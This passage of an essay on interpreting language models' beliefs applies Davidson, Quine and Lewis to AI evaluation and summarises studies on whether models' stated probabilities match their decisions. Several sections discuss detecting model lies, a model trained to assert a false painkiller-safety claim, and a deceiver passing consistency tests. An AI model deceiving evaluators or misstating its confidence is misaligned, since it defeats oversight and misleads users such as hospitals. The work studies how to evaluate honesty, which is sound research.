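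Davidson also became more modest about what he had achieved. In "Afterthoughts" (1987), he wrote that he would have changed the title of "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" if it hadn't already appeared. *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic* (Eelink, 2014) quotes another passage from "Afterthoughts", in which Davidson says that he had set out to describe what makes communication possible, not to refute the sceptic, and that anyone who accepted his description could "tell the sceptic to get lost". He still thought that belief was by nature mostly true.

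He also withdrew a claim about knowledge. In 1983 he had suggested that people who reflect on what a belief is can come to see that most of their basic beliefs are true. By 1999 he regretted having offered his argument as the reason these true beliefs count as knowledge, because then only people with the correct philosophy would know anything. He now held that people are justified in trusting their perceptual beliefs whether or not they have heard of the argument. Sosa takes this to mean that the justification comes from the reliability of such beliefs, not from any reason the believer could give.

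### From most beliefs to one belief

Sosa asks how the conclusion would help someone who accepted it. Suppose malicious technicians take wireless control of a man's brain overnight. His memories and concepts come from an ordinary life, so his general picture of the world is as accurate as anyone's. But when he wakes up and thinks he can see a window, he is wrong. Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out, and the man can't use it to tell whether it has happened to him.

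An evaluator is in much the same position. Suppose she has attributed a thousand beliefs to a language model and 95% of them are true. (The figures are only illustrative, since Davidson's argument doesn't yield a percentage.) Fifty of the beliefs are false, but she can't tell which from the percentage alone, because roughly 10⁸⁵ different sets of fifty would give the same figure.

Suppose 950 of a model's 1,000 beliefs are true. An evaluator who picks one at random can be 95% confident that it is true. But evaluators usually investigate a belief because something seems wrong, perhaps because the model has contradicted itself or an expert disagrees with it. If these warning signs pick out 40 of the 50 false beliefs and 60 of the 950 true ones, only 60% of the suspicious beliefs are true. Bueno argues in *Davidson and Skepticism* that Davidson's conclusion does not answer what he calls lottery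 scepticism. Lotteries illustrate the difficulty, since nobody knows that a particular ticket will lose merely because nearly all tickets do.

Davidson's presumption covered only beliefs that cohere with most of the rest. Checking for coherence will catch some mistakes, but it won't settle whether the seventy-year-old man whose record a model has read has kidney disease. Either answer would fit with the model's beliefs that kidneys filter blood and that kidney disease becomes more common with age. These general beliefs help to show that the model is thinking about kidney disease, but not what it thinks about this man. Sosa adds that the presumption is too generous, because it would give an astrologer's beliefs some initial justification along with an astronomer's, and we would still have to tell them apart.

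Relying on the average could be especially misleading in a test of honesty. Suppose the model tells the man that his kidneys are healthy when they aren't. If 95% of its beliefs are true, an evaluator might reason that it probably believes the truth and is therefore lying. Nearly every honest mistake would then look like a lie. The principle of humanity is a better guide, because an evaluator who follows it asks whether a system with this training and this record would have been likely to get the answer wrong.

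### What does "mostly" mean?

Beliefs are also hard to count. A doctor who believes that a man has two kidneys presumably also believes that he has fewer than three, fewer than four, and so on. Davidson accepted that a person might have infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones, so he couldn't have meant "most" as a simple proportion. Ward follows Bruce Vermazen in reading "most" as giving extra weight to the beliefs that many others depend on. Reynolds settles for broad agreement on many of the important topics, which he admits is rather vague.

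An evaluator can avoid the infinities by using a fixed list of questions, but she still has to interpret the answers before she can mark them. Suppose a model gives a verdict on each of a thousand patients. Perhaps 900 of the verdicts are true if they express beliefs about the patients' kidneys, and 950 if they express beliefs about what a doctor would write after reading each record. An interpreter who simply maximised truth would choose the beliefs about doctors. She might often make this kind of choice, since pretraining improves a model's predictions of what people write.

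A high proportion of true beliefs may therefore reflect how the interpreter assigned contents, and be weak evidence of how much the model knows about kidneys. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't have this problem, because the tester decides in advance what counts as a correct answer. Such a test can show that a model is wrong 80% of the time, which an interpreter could never discover if she revised her account of the model's words until the model came out mostly right.

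### Are language models a special case?

Language models learn from novels, forum arguments, outdated textbooks and authors who contradict each other. The fiction casts less doubt on Davidson's conclusion than it might seem to, because his claim was about plain features of the world, such as that bullets kill people and rain makes them wet. Most detective novels get these right even though they invent the murder. A model can also predict what an astrologer will write without believing in astrology, provided its beliefs about astrologers are true.

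Authors who contradict each other cause more difficulty. If a model asserts a claim in one conversation and denies it in another, and an evaluator attributes both beliefs, exactly one of them is true. So if 950 of a model's thousand beliefs are true, they can include at most fifty such pairs. If the model contradicted itself on more claims than that, the evaluator would have to attribute a lower proportion of true beliefs or conclude that the model doesn't believe everything it asserts. Davidson's argument is about beliefs, so a model that mostly asserted falsehoods wouldn't refute it.

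It is harder to explain why a model's beliefs would be mostly true in the first place. A child learns the word "fire" near fires, but a text-only model learns it from the writing of people who learned it that way, so the argument from causes applies to the model only indirectly, if at all. The argument then needs the further premise that the writers were mostly right and that training preserved what they were right about. Stoutland mentions another reason to think that people's beliefs are mostly true, which is that a species that was wrong about nearly everything wouldn't have survived. This reason doesn't depend on Davidson's theory. Training puts some similar pressure on a model, because raters tend to mark down obvious mistakes, but the pressure is weaker where raters can't spot the mistake or prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

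Developers can also train a model to say false things. Suppose they retrained one to swap "black" and "white" everywhere, so that it called snow black and coal white. An interpreter who met it for the first time would take "black" to mean white and conclude that it was right about snow, while an evaluator who read its sentences as ordinary English would conclude that it was wrong about both snow and coal.

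Suppose the developers train the model to make a single false claim, that a certain painkiller is safe for people with kidney disease, without changing its other answers. Giving "safe" or "kidney" a new meaning would make this sentence true but many others false, so the interpreter should keep the words' usual meanings. The model may believe the claim, or it may only have learned to say it. She can't use charity to decide which, because Davidson allows for much more error than one extra false belief among a thousand.

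## How much does behaviour leave open?

An interpreter may apply charity as carefully as possible and still end up with two accounts of a speaker that fit everything he says and does. Philosophers call this *indeterminacy*. How much it matters depends on what she wants to know. An evaluator predicting whether a language model will recommend a test can ignore some differences between the accounts that would matter a great deal if she wanted to know whether the model had lied.

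### What does a word refer to?

In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and checks by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to rabbits and no to an owl. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, another linguist could use the same evidence to translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an ear still attached to it. "Brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit the evidence just as well.

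The linguist could try to settle the question by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If he says yes, he seems to mean the whole rabbit, since an ear isn't a foot. Quine replied that she has to translate "the same as" too. If those words mean "part of the same rabbit as", the speaker can say yes and still be talking about parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on the linguist's question, but Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that a translator could always make further adjustments to keep the odd translation consistent with the speaker's answers.

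Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that the choice of translation would stay open even for someone who had settled on a complete theory of the physical world. But he thought the only physical facts relevant to meaning were facts about observable behaviour. A representationalist can reply that a complete theory would also describe the speaker's brain, and that something in it might stand for rabbits and not for their parts.

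The rabbit example works because rabbits and rabbit parts always turn up together, but the *permutation argument* doesn't depend on this. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, regards it as a fundamental challenge to interpretationist theories of what words mean, because it seems to show that "London" could just as well refer to Sydney.

The argument starts from an ordinary account of some English words, on which "Paris" refers to Paris, "Rome" refers to Rome, and "is in France" is true of whatever is in France. Now pair Paris with Rome, so that each is the other's *partner*, and let everything else be its own partner. A new account of the same words goes like this:

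- "Paris" refers to Rome.
- "Rome" refers to Paris.
- Every other name refers to what it referred to before.
- "Is in France" is true of a thing if and only if the thing's partner is in France.

On this account, "Paris is in France" means that Rome's partner is in France. Rome's partner is Paris, so the sentence is still true. "Rome is in France" means that Paris's partner is in France, which is still false because Paris's partner is Rome. The same adjustment works for relations. If "is north of" is true of two things whenever the first thing's partner is north of the second's, then "Paris is north of Rome" stays true. "Something is in France" also stays true, because something has a partner in France exactly when something is in France.

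The two accounts also agree about situations that haven't arisen. If Paris became part of Belgium, "Paris is in France" would become false on both. This makes the new account much harder to rule out than the theory that connected "Schnee ist weiss" with green grass. Pointing doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Williams notes that when someone holds up a ball and says "that", the word could refer to the *Titanic*, provided the interpretation of everything else changes to match.

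Some philosophers doubt that Davidson's own method leads to this result. Jackman argues that it does so only if we also assume the "Permutation Principle", which is roughly that if one theory fits all the evidence, so does any theory produced from it by a swap of this kind. Williams argues in *Permutations and Foster Problems* that this assumption would bring back other objections to Davidson's theory of meaning.

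Davidson accepted the argument but thought it was harmless. He compared rival accounts of reference to temperature scales. Readings of 20°C and 68°F give the same temperature, and a formula converts either into the other. Only what the scales have in common is real. Similarly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that meaning is the structure that all successful interpretations share. In the case of Paris and Rome, they share the conditions under which each whole sentence is true.

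This is a good answer for an evaluator. If she says that a model believes that Paris is in France, both accounts agree about what would make the belief true, and nothing she might do with the model depends on which account she chooses. But she has to avoid mixing them. If she took "Paris" from one account and "is in France" from the other, she would think the model was very bad at geography, just as someone who read 68 degrees Fahrenheit as Celsius would think a mild day was dangerously hot. A model that really confused the two cities would make mistakes in its behaviour, such as saying that Paris is in Italy or sending travellers to the wrong airport.

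Davidson gave the same answer about someone who calls emeralds "blue". As with the model that swaps "black" and "white", an interpreter can either reinterpret the word or attribute a mistake, and Davidson thought that either was acceptable if she applied it consistently. But here the speaker is mistaken under only one of the two interpretations. An evaluator who reports that a model has a false belief about emeralds therefore also needs to report what she took "blue" to mean, just as a temperature reading needs a scale.

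### Is it a belief or a desire?

Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose a model recommends a test for the seventy-year-old man. One explanation is that it is 30% confident that he has kidney disease, and values testing him at +8 if he is sick and −2 if he is healthy, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Testing then has an expected value of (0.3 × 8) − (0.7 × 2) = 1.0, so the model recommends it.

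But the model might be only 10% confident that he is sick and care more about not missing the disease. If it values testing at +24 when he is sick and about −1.56 when he is healthy, testing is worth (0.1 × 24) − (0.9 × 1.56), which is again 1.0.

| Confidence that he is sick | Value of testing if sick | Value of testing if healthy | Overall value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +8 | −2 | 1.0 |
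| 10% | +24 | −1.56 | 1.0 |

There is a general recipe for constructing such rivals. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world *s*, such as the man's being sick, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the value of taking action *a* in that state. The agent chooses the action with the highest total of *p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*) across all the states. Now take any other probabilities *p′* that are above zero for the same states, and define new values:

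*u′*(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s*)/*p′*(*s*)

Multiplying *u′*(*a*, *s*) by *p′*(*s*) cancels *p′*(*s*) and leaves *p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*). So every action has the same total as before, and the two accounts predict the same choice from any set of actions whose results depend on these states. In the man's case, the recipe multiplies the values for the state where he is sick by 3 (0.3/0.1) and those for the state where he is healthy by about 0.78 (0.7/0.9).

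An interpreter can block this by assuming *state-independent utility*, that is, that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whatever state the world is in. If a point in a game is worth the same to the model whether or not the man is sick, the two multipliers must be equal. Each set of probabilities adds up to one, so the probabilities must then be the same. Ramsey's method relied on this assumption in its requirement that the speaker not care about snow for its own sake.

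The assumption applies only to prizes the model could win in either state. It doesn't restrict how much the model values catching a disease in a sick man compared with sparing a healthy man a test, because each outcome is possible in only one state. An interpreter therefore needs something like points or money to put the two states on a common scale.

People don't always satisfy the assumption. Suppose a woman buys a £200 policy that will pay her children £100,000 if she dies this year. If money were worth the same to her whether she lived or died, she would have to think her chance of dying was at least about one in 500. But she may think it is one in 1,000, and buy the policy because her children would need the money much more if she died.

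Choices can't show whether a model satisfies it either, since the rival accounts predict the same choices. Even a payment designed to reward honest forecasts doesn't help. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes one called the Brier score. It pays a forecaster who announces probability *x* 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If she values a dollar equally in both cases, she expects to do best by announcing her real confidence.

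Suppose the model is 10% confident that the man is sick, but values each dollar at 3 if he is sick and 0.78 if he is healthy. The expected value of announcing *x* is 0.1 × 3 × (1 − (1 − *x*)²) + 0.9 × 0.78 × (1 − *x*²). The products are 0.3 and roughly 0.7, so the best announcement is about 30%, the same as for a model that was 30% confident.

Herrmann and Levinstein raise a more basic objection to using such payments on language models: a model can't receive money and might not care about it if it could. Experimenters can tell a model what each outcome is worth, but this settles its desires only if it adopts those values. Saying that the model wants to predict text well doesn't help much either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that this is like saying that an animal wants to spread its genes, which animals don't think about.

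Lewis offers the best way to choose between the accounts. His version of the principle of charity covers desires as well as beliefs, so an interpreter should attribute to someone the desires that person ought to have in their circumstances. It would be strange for a model to value a point almost four times as much because a stranger's kidneys were diseased, so the interpreter should reject the account on which it does, unless something explains the difference.

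This is less convincing when the outcomes matter in themselves. Suppose raters penalised a model heavily during posttraining for missing serious illnesses, and only slightly for recommending unnecessary tests. We could then quite reasonably think that the model had low confidence that the disease was present and a strong aversion to missing it.

An evaluator who only wants to predict which tests the model will recommend can use either account. The choice matters if she wants to know whether the model is honest. If the model says that the man has a 30% chance of kidney disease, it is sincere on one account and exaggerating on the other.

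It also matters to anyone who uses the model's probability without its values. Suppose a hospital shares the original values of +8 and −2, accepts 30% as the model's confidence and orders the test. If the model was actually 10% confident, and 10% was the better estimate, the test was worth (0.1 × 8) − (0.9 × 2) = −1.0 to the hospital, which should not have ordered it. Davidson's comparison with temperature doesn't solve this problem, because the hospital has the number but doesn't know the scale.

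### "This is true" or "this is what informed people write"?

When a model says that a man has kidney disease, it might believe that he has the disease, or only that an informed person who read his record would write that he does. Usually both beliefs are true or both are false. Pretraining seems to favour the second belief, but it doesn't rule out the first, since keeping track of the truth may help a model predict text.

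Unlike the two accounts of "Paris", these beliefs would be true in different circumstances, so an evaluator can look for cases where only one of them is true. The evaluator can easily test whether a model merely reports what *most* people write. Many people write that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model that denies this isn't following the majority.

Testing whether the model reports what *informed* people write is harder, because the evaluator needs a case where informed people are wrong and the model could discover the error. Suppose every textbook prints the same faulty formula for estimating kidney function, and the evaluator gives the model measurements that expose the fault. A model that reports only what informed people write should repeat the formula, whereas one that reports the facts about kidneys should correct it.

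The evaluator could also use cases in which people knowingly leave something out. Suppose doctors in one clinic avoid recording kidney disease because the diagnosis makes insurance more expensive. She can ask the model whether a patient has the disease and what his doctor will write. If the model answers that he has it and that the doctor won't record it, and both answers are regularly right, the model can at least distinguish having the disease from having it recorded.

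Someone who thinks the model's beliefs are about what people write can revise the claim after each test. Perhaps the model believes that informed people *would* write this if they had checked the formula and had no reason to hide anything. This would explain the results, but it also brings the proposed content closer to the truth. If the imagined writers had all possible evidence and unlimited time, what they wrote would differ from the truth only on questions that no evidence could settle, such as whether Caesar had an odd number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon. The model couldn't answer those questions either, so its behaviour couldn't show which of the two contents its beliefs have, and the difference wouldn't matter to an evaluator.

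More troublingly, the model's answers might follow the truth in the kinds of cases people have tested and follow informed opinion everywhere else. This would fit every test result so far. It resembles Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", a property that green things have until a certain time and blue things have afterwards. Someone who used "green" to mean "grue" would agree with everyone else about what is green until that time.

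Lewis answered that some properties are more *natural* than others, and that words refer to the most natural things that fit how people use them. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't, so "green" means green rather than grue. The same rule favours the ordinary account of "Paris", since on the rival account "is in France" is true of Rome and of everything in France except Paris. It also counts against attributing a belief that is about kidneys in tested cases and about doctors' opinions in others.

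According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis proposed this in response to Hilary Putnam. Putnam had argued that any further condition on what words refer to is just more words, which an interpreter could reinterpret like the rest. Lewis can reply that the rule requires only that words refer to things that really are alike, and that speakers don't have to describe this naturalness. Pieces of gold would resemble each other even if nobody had ever said so.

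In *Lewis on magnetism*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the theory Lewis built on this idea is unattractive and was never his considered view, while Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride claim to have decisive evidence that it was. In 1975 Lewis had been content to leave some things open, and thought people should be suspicious of any method that was supposed to settle whether "gavagai" was true of rabbits or of stages in their lives.

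Naturalness rules out strange mixtures more easily than it settles whether a model's belief is about kidney disease or about what informed people write about it. Cases of kidney disease have much in common, but so do doctors' habits of diagnosis, which researchers can study in their own right. A text-only model receives only text, so the simplest description of what its answers follow might even be about text. Williams shows that Lewis's rule can go wrong in a similar way for language in general. If the world is complicated enough and a language simple enough, the rule can give words definite but wrong referents.

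Lewis's answer also concedes that what people say and do isn't enough to settle what a word refers to, since naturalness is needed too. An evaluator can still prefer the simpler explanation of her results, as scientists generally do. This gives her some reason to expect the model to keep tracking the truth in new cases, but testing some of those cases would give her better evidence.

She has good reason to do so, because one content can be true and the other false when informed people are wrong, and those are often the cases where a model would be most useful. Suppose doctors routinely miss kidney disease in patients like the seventy-year-old man. If the model's verdicts are about what doctors would write, they could all be correct and still never help anyone notice the mistake.

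### How precise is a belief?

Sometimes two descriptions of a belief differ only in how specific they are. In an example from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, someone arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. Many descriptions of this person's belief would fit, such as that the card is on the bed, somewhere in the bedroom, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. There may be no fact about which one gives the content of the belief.

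A follow-up question doesn't always settle what someone already believed. If a colleague asks where at home the card is, the person may think back over the morning and decide that it must be in the coat. That answer may express a new belief rather than report one the person already had. The same can happen with a language model, since each question adds text for it to respond to.

Interpretationists can easily accept this. Dennett thinks that two interpretations can be equally good and better than any other, and that no further fact then makes one of them correct. Representationalists may hope that an inner state is more precise than the behaviour, but it could be vague too. Naturalness doesn't help much, since being in a cupboard is hardly more natural than being in a coat pocket.

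This kind of indeterminacy is usually harmless, because an evaluator can describe the belief no more precisely than the behaviour allows. Suppose a model says that something is wrong with a man's kidneys and recommends a blood test. It might believe that he has chronic kidney disease, that his kidneys are filtering badly, or just that they need checking. Any of these beliefs would explain the recommendation, so the evaluator can report that the model suspects a kidney problem.

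She would be wrong to choose the most specific description of the model's belief and then mark the model against it. Suppose the man turns out to have a temporary kidney injury caused by dehydration. If she had recorded the model's belief as "he has chronic kidney disease", she would count an error that the model may never have made. If his treatment depends on the difference, she can ask the model what it would do if his next blood test came back normal. A model that had concluded he had chronic disease should try to explain the normal result, while one that had only suspected a problem could drop the suspicion.

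## Do a model's answers and choices fit a single set of beliefs?

When an evaluator says that a model is 30% confident that a man has kidney disease, the evaluator is also predicting the model's other answers and choices, such as the phrase it picks to describe his risk and the bets it accepts. If these were unrelated, attributing a degree of confidence to the model would not help an observer predict what it will do next.

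Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models they tested behave much as they would if they had a single set of beliefs. Other researchers have reported that models bet against their own stated confidence or give probabilities that don't add up. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers count different things as agreement.

### Sixteen answers about each case

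Besides the kidney patients, Smolin and Wilder used the party game Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolf among them. The model read a transcript of a game between other language models, limited to what one player could see, and judged whether another player was the werewolf. Smolin and Wilder also gave the model descriptions of two versions of a social-science survey experiment and asked it to forecast whether the first would produce a higher average response.

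Each of these three domains had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 questions about every case. For three of the questions, it had to say how likely the event was, once as a number, once as one of five phrases and once as one of five ranges. The other 13 required a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. Four gave a probability threshold (5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%), four offered a bet, and four stated the costs of error. The bets and costs were chosen to match the thresholds.

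Each question came in its own prompt, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

### A belief as one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder supposed that a model has a single degree of belief about each case. This *latent belief*, *z*, is a number between 0 and 1 that can't be observed directly. They also supposed that each answer depends only on *z* and on chance, which affects each answer independently. Under these assumptions, any correlation between a model's answers about the same patient must come from *z*.

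For a yes-or-no decision, the link between belief and action is:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

The left side concerns the probability that the model takes the action, such as screening the patient, given its latent belief. The *logit* of a probability *p* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is zero when *p* is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The constants *α* and *β* describe how the model responds to a particular question, and the researchers estimated them from the data.

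The model is as likely to act as not when the right side equals zero, which happens when logit(*z*) = −*α*/*β*. If *α* is 2.77 and *β* is 2, this switching point is 20%. A model with a latent belief of 30% would then recommend screening about 75% of the time, and one with a latent belief of 10% about 16% of the time. If *α* were 13.86 and *β* were 10, the switching point would still be 20%, but the model would almost always recommend screening at 30% and almost never at 10%. The larger *β* is, the more strictly the model acts on its belief.

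Smolin and Wilder required *β* to be positive. If it were negative, the model would become less likely to screen a patient as it grew more confident that he was ill, and if it were zero, its confidence would not affect the decision. The equation might still fit such behaviour, but *z* would no longer function as a belief in the disease.

Restrictions like this also keep the test from being too easy to pass. If *z* could affect the answers in any way, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, its first 13 binary digits could list the 13 decisions.

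### How well does one number predict the answers?

The researchers estimated the constants from four-fifths of the cases and tested the model on the rest. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

They scored the predictions in two ways. The *concordance index* is the fraction of pairs that the predictions put in the right order. For example, a patient the model screened should have a higher predicted chance of screening than one it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. *R²* is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

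Scores broadly rose with the models' general capability. The capable models had concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95 and *R²* of about 60% to 90%, while the weaker ones scored much lower. Allowing each case a second latent number barely improved the predictions. If the models had based their statements on one thing and their decisions on another, a second number should have helped.

A harder test is whether an observer can predict answers to a kind of question that played no part in the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder used the same *α* and *β* for every framing and added the threshold *τ* that the instructions implied:

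logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

They fitted this equation to two framings, such as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict answers in the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in the third, then combined both tests. In the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and *R²* was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. An observer could therefore learn how a strong model acts on its beliefs in Werewolf and use this to predict its decisions about patients, inferring *z* from its other answers about each patient. This worked much less well with weaker models.

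In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, so evaluators may not need 16 answers.

A good fit shows that the model's responses behave as if a single quantity governed them. It doesn't show that the quantity is an accurate estimate, because fitting *z* requires no information about who is actually ill. It also doesn't show what the quantity is about, because *z* would fit equally well if we interpreted it as the model's confidence that a doctor would write down the diagnosis.

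### What makes 30% mean 30%?

The decisions alone don't show how confident the model is. Suppose an observer subtracts 1.35 from the logit of every latent belief, which turns 30% into 10% and 50% into about 21%. If she also adds 1.35*β* to *α* for each decision, the first equation predicts exactly the same choices as before. She can tell that the model is more confident about one patient than another, but not what probability the model gives to either.

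Smolin and Wilder use the model's stated probabilities to fix the scale. They assume that these vary around *z* and equal it on average, so that when a model writes "0.3" it means about 30%. This is the ordinary meaning of the numeral, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it that way.

The instructions provide a way to check this. A model told to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% should switch from not screening to screening when its latent belief reaches 20%. The researchers plotted where three models switched. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B.

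The weaker models also switched choices at different levels of confidence depending on whether equivalent decisions were framed as bets, costs or thresholds, which psychologists call a *framing effect*. They often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing. Their answers rise and fall together but don't share a scale. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief, but may not hold them as probabilities.

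The check also assumes that the model adopts the payoffs in its instructions. A model with its own strong aversion to missing a disease might screen patients at a lower confidence than those payoffs warrant, and an observer who assumed it had adopted them would overestimate its confidence. This is less plausible for GPT-5.6 Terra, because its stated probabilities would have to be distorted in a way that cancelled the aversion, and a similar distortion would be needed in Werewolf.

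Stated confidence might still be something other than an estimate of probability. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered a question, reported their confidence and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. Such confidence would predict a model's choices very well, but partly because it expressed a readiness to act. Kumaran studied models' confidence in their own answers, so the finding may not apply when a model reports the probability that a patient is ill.

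### Does reasoning change the belief?

A model can give different probabilities for the same patient when given the same prompt twice. Smolin and Wilder tested whether this is just noise in the final answer or whether the model reaches different views as it reasons. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model reason through the prompt five separate times, without telling it to settle on a number. They then continued each line of reasoning five times with a request for a probability.

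Within a case, the choice of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the answers. If the reasoning had made no difference, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning would have been no more alike than answers that followed different pieces. For example, answers might be around 35% after reasoning focused on the man's age, but around 15% after reasoning focused on his not having diabetes.

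Predictions also improved when the researchers inferred *z* from answers that followed the same reasoning as the answers they were predicting. Answers that followed different reasoning still helped, which suggests that conversations with the same model start from similar views. An evaluator testing for lies should therefore try to measure the belief after the same reasoning that led to the suspicious statement. In a fresh conversation, the model may reach a different conclusion, and she may mistake the difference for evidence of a lie.

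### Do models act on more than they report?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set a stricter standard for stated probabilities. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They used 200 cases per task and repeated each case five times. Each model stated the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

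Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only 40 of them. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about each patient's risk, the 40 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 60. If the disease is more common among the 40, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

This test works for any preferences that depend only on what the model does and whether the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues need that condition because a model whose preferences could differ for each patient record might make any choice without having beliefs about the disease.

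All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers measured how much the error in predicting who was ill fell when they used the model's decision as well as its stated probability. The average reduction was 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6.2% with minimal reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. Across tasks, it ranged from 2.1% for fever to 16.3% for heart disease. The reduction was zero for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, so a model can fail the formal test without any practical effect.

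They also tested whether the models' choices moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. The results were compatible with this but less clear in six more, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task definitely broke the rule.

The failures look worse for the idea of a single belief than they are. Suppose a model has a latent belief of 40% about one patient and 20% about another, but happens to say 30% for both. It will be more likely to diagnose the first, and if its beliefs are any good, the first is also more likely to be ill. Its decisions would then contain information missing from its statements, even though one belief about each patient governed both. Yamin and colleagues treat the stated probability as the belief itself, whereas Smolin and Wilder treat it as an imperfect measurement of the belief. When the latter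 used all 16 answers to infer *z*, the decisions of capable models contained little further information about the truth. (Wilder worked on both papers.)

Yamin and colleagues show that a model that passes such tests behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent who holds the stated beliefs. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too, so passing wouldn't prove that the reports were sincere.

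### Why do models bet against their stated confidence?

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) give the most striking evidence against a single set of beliefs in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and smaller Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence, then showed it the market's probability and had it place a bet.

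A model that is 60% confident of an event should bet on it when the market probability is 40%. No model chose the side that matched its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models were often wrong more than half the time. Trouble with the arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin. The bets also weren't random, since the models mostly kept betting in the same direction when the payoff rule changed.

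The models did somewhat better in two other experiments. In one, they could look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and it was practically absent for some combinations of model and measure. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong. Models tended to defend the answers they were more confident in, but they were far from consistent.

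*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026) reports a similar gap. Models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right, but they kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. They would have scored better by declining to answer whenever their stated confidence was too low.

The age of the models probably explains part of the contrast with Smolin and Wilder, whose weaker models also did badly. It can't explain all of it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Pal and colleagues found that consistency correlated moderately with task performance (0.51 on average) and only weakly with calibration (0.17). A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the events it rates 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

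The scoring also differs. In their main test, Smolin and Wilder estimate a separate switching point for each question. A model that always needs some extra confidence before it bets can score very well, because the observer learns to expect this. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best one for the stated confidence, so the same habit counts as an inconsistency whenever it changes the bet.

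The model may also revise its own probability after seeing the market's, which reflects other forecasters' opinions. But this doesn't easily explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that started at 60% and saw a market probability of 40% might come down to 45%, and should then still bet that the event will happen. It would have reason to bet against the event only if its probability fell below 40%.

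The results also depend on how confidence is measured. Consistency, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.36 when Pal and colleagues used the model's stated confidence, 0.47 when they used the probabilities of its answer tokens, and 0.61 when they used how often an answer recurred over repeated runs. However, they used the last measure in only one experiment and only on the smaller models. They think that probably none of the measures fully captures what the model acts on, and that a model probably sometimes has no fixed confidence to capture. Combining 16 answers, as Smolin and Wilder do, helps when the measure is poor, but not when the model has no stable belief.

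### Do the probabilities add up?

A model could act consistently on its belief about each patient and still hold beliefs that conflict with one another. Suppose it estimates that a man has a 20% chance of being a smoker, and that his chance of kidney disease is 40% if he smokes and 10% if he doesn't. His overall chance should be (0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 16%. If the model's estimate is 25%, its probabilities are *incoherent*. Someone who used them as betting prices would accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money.

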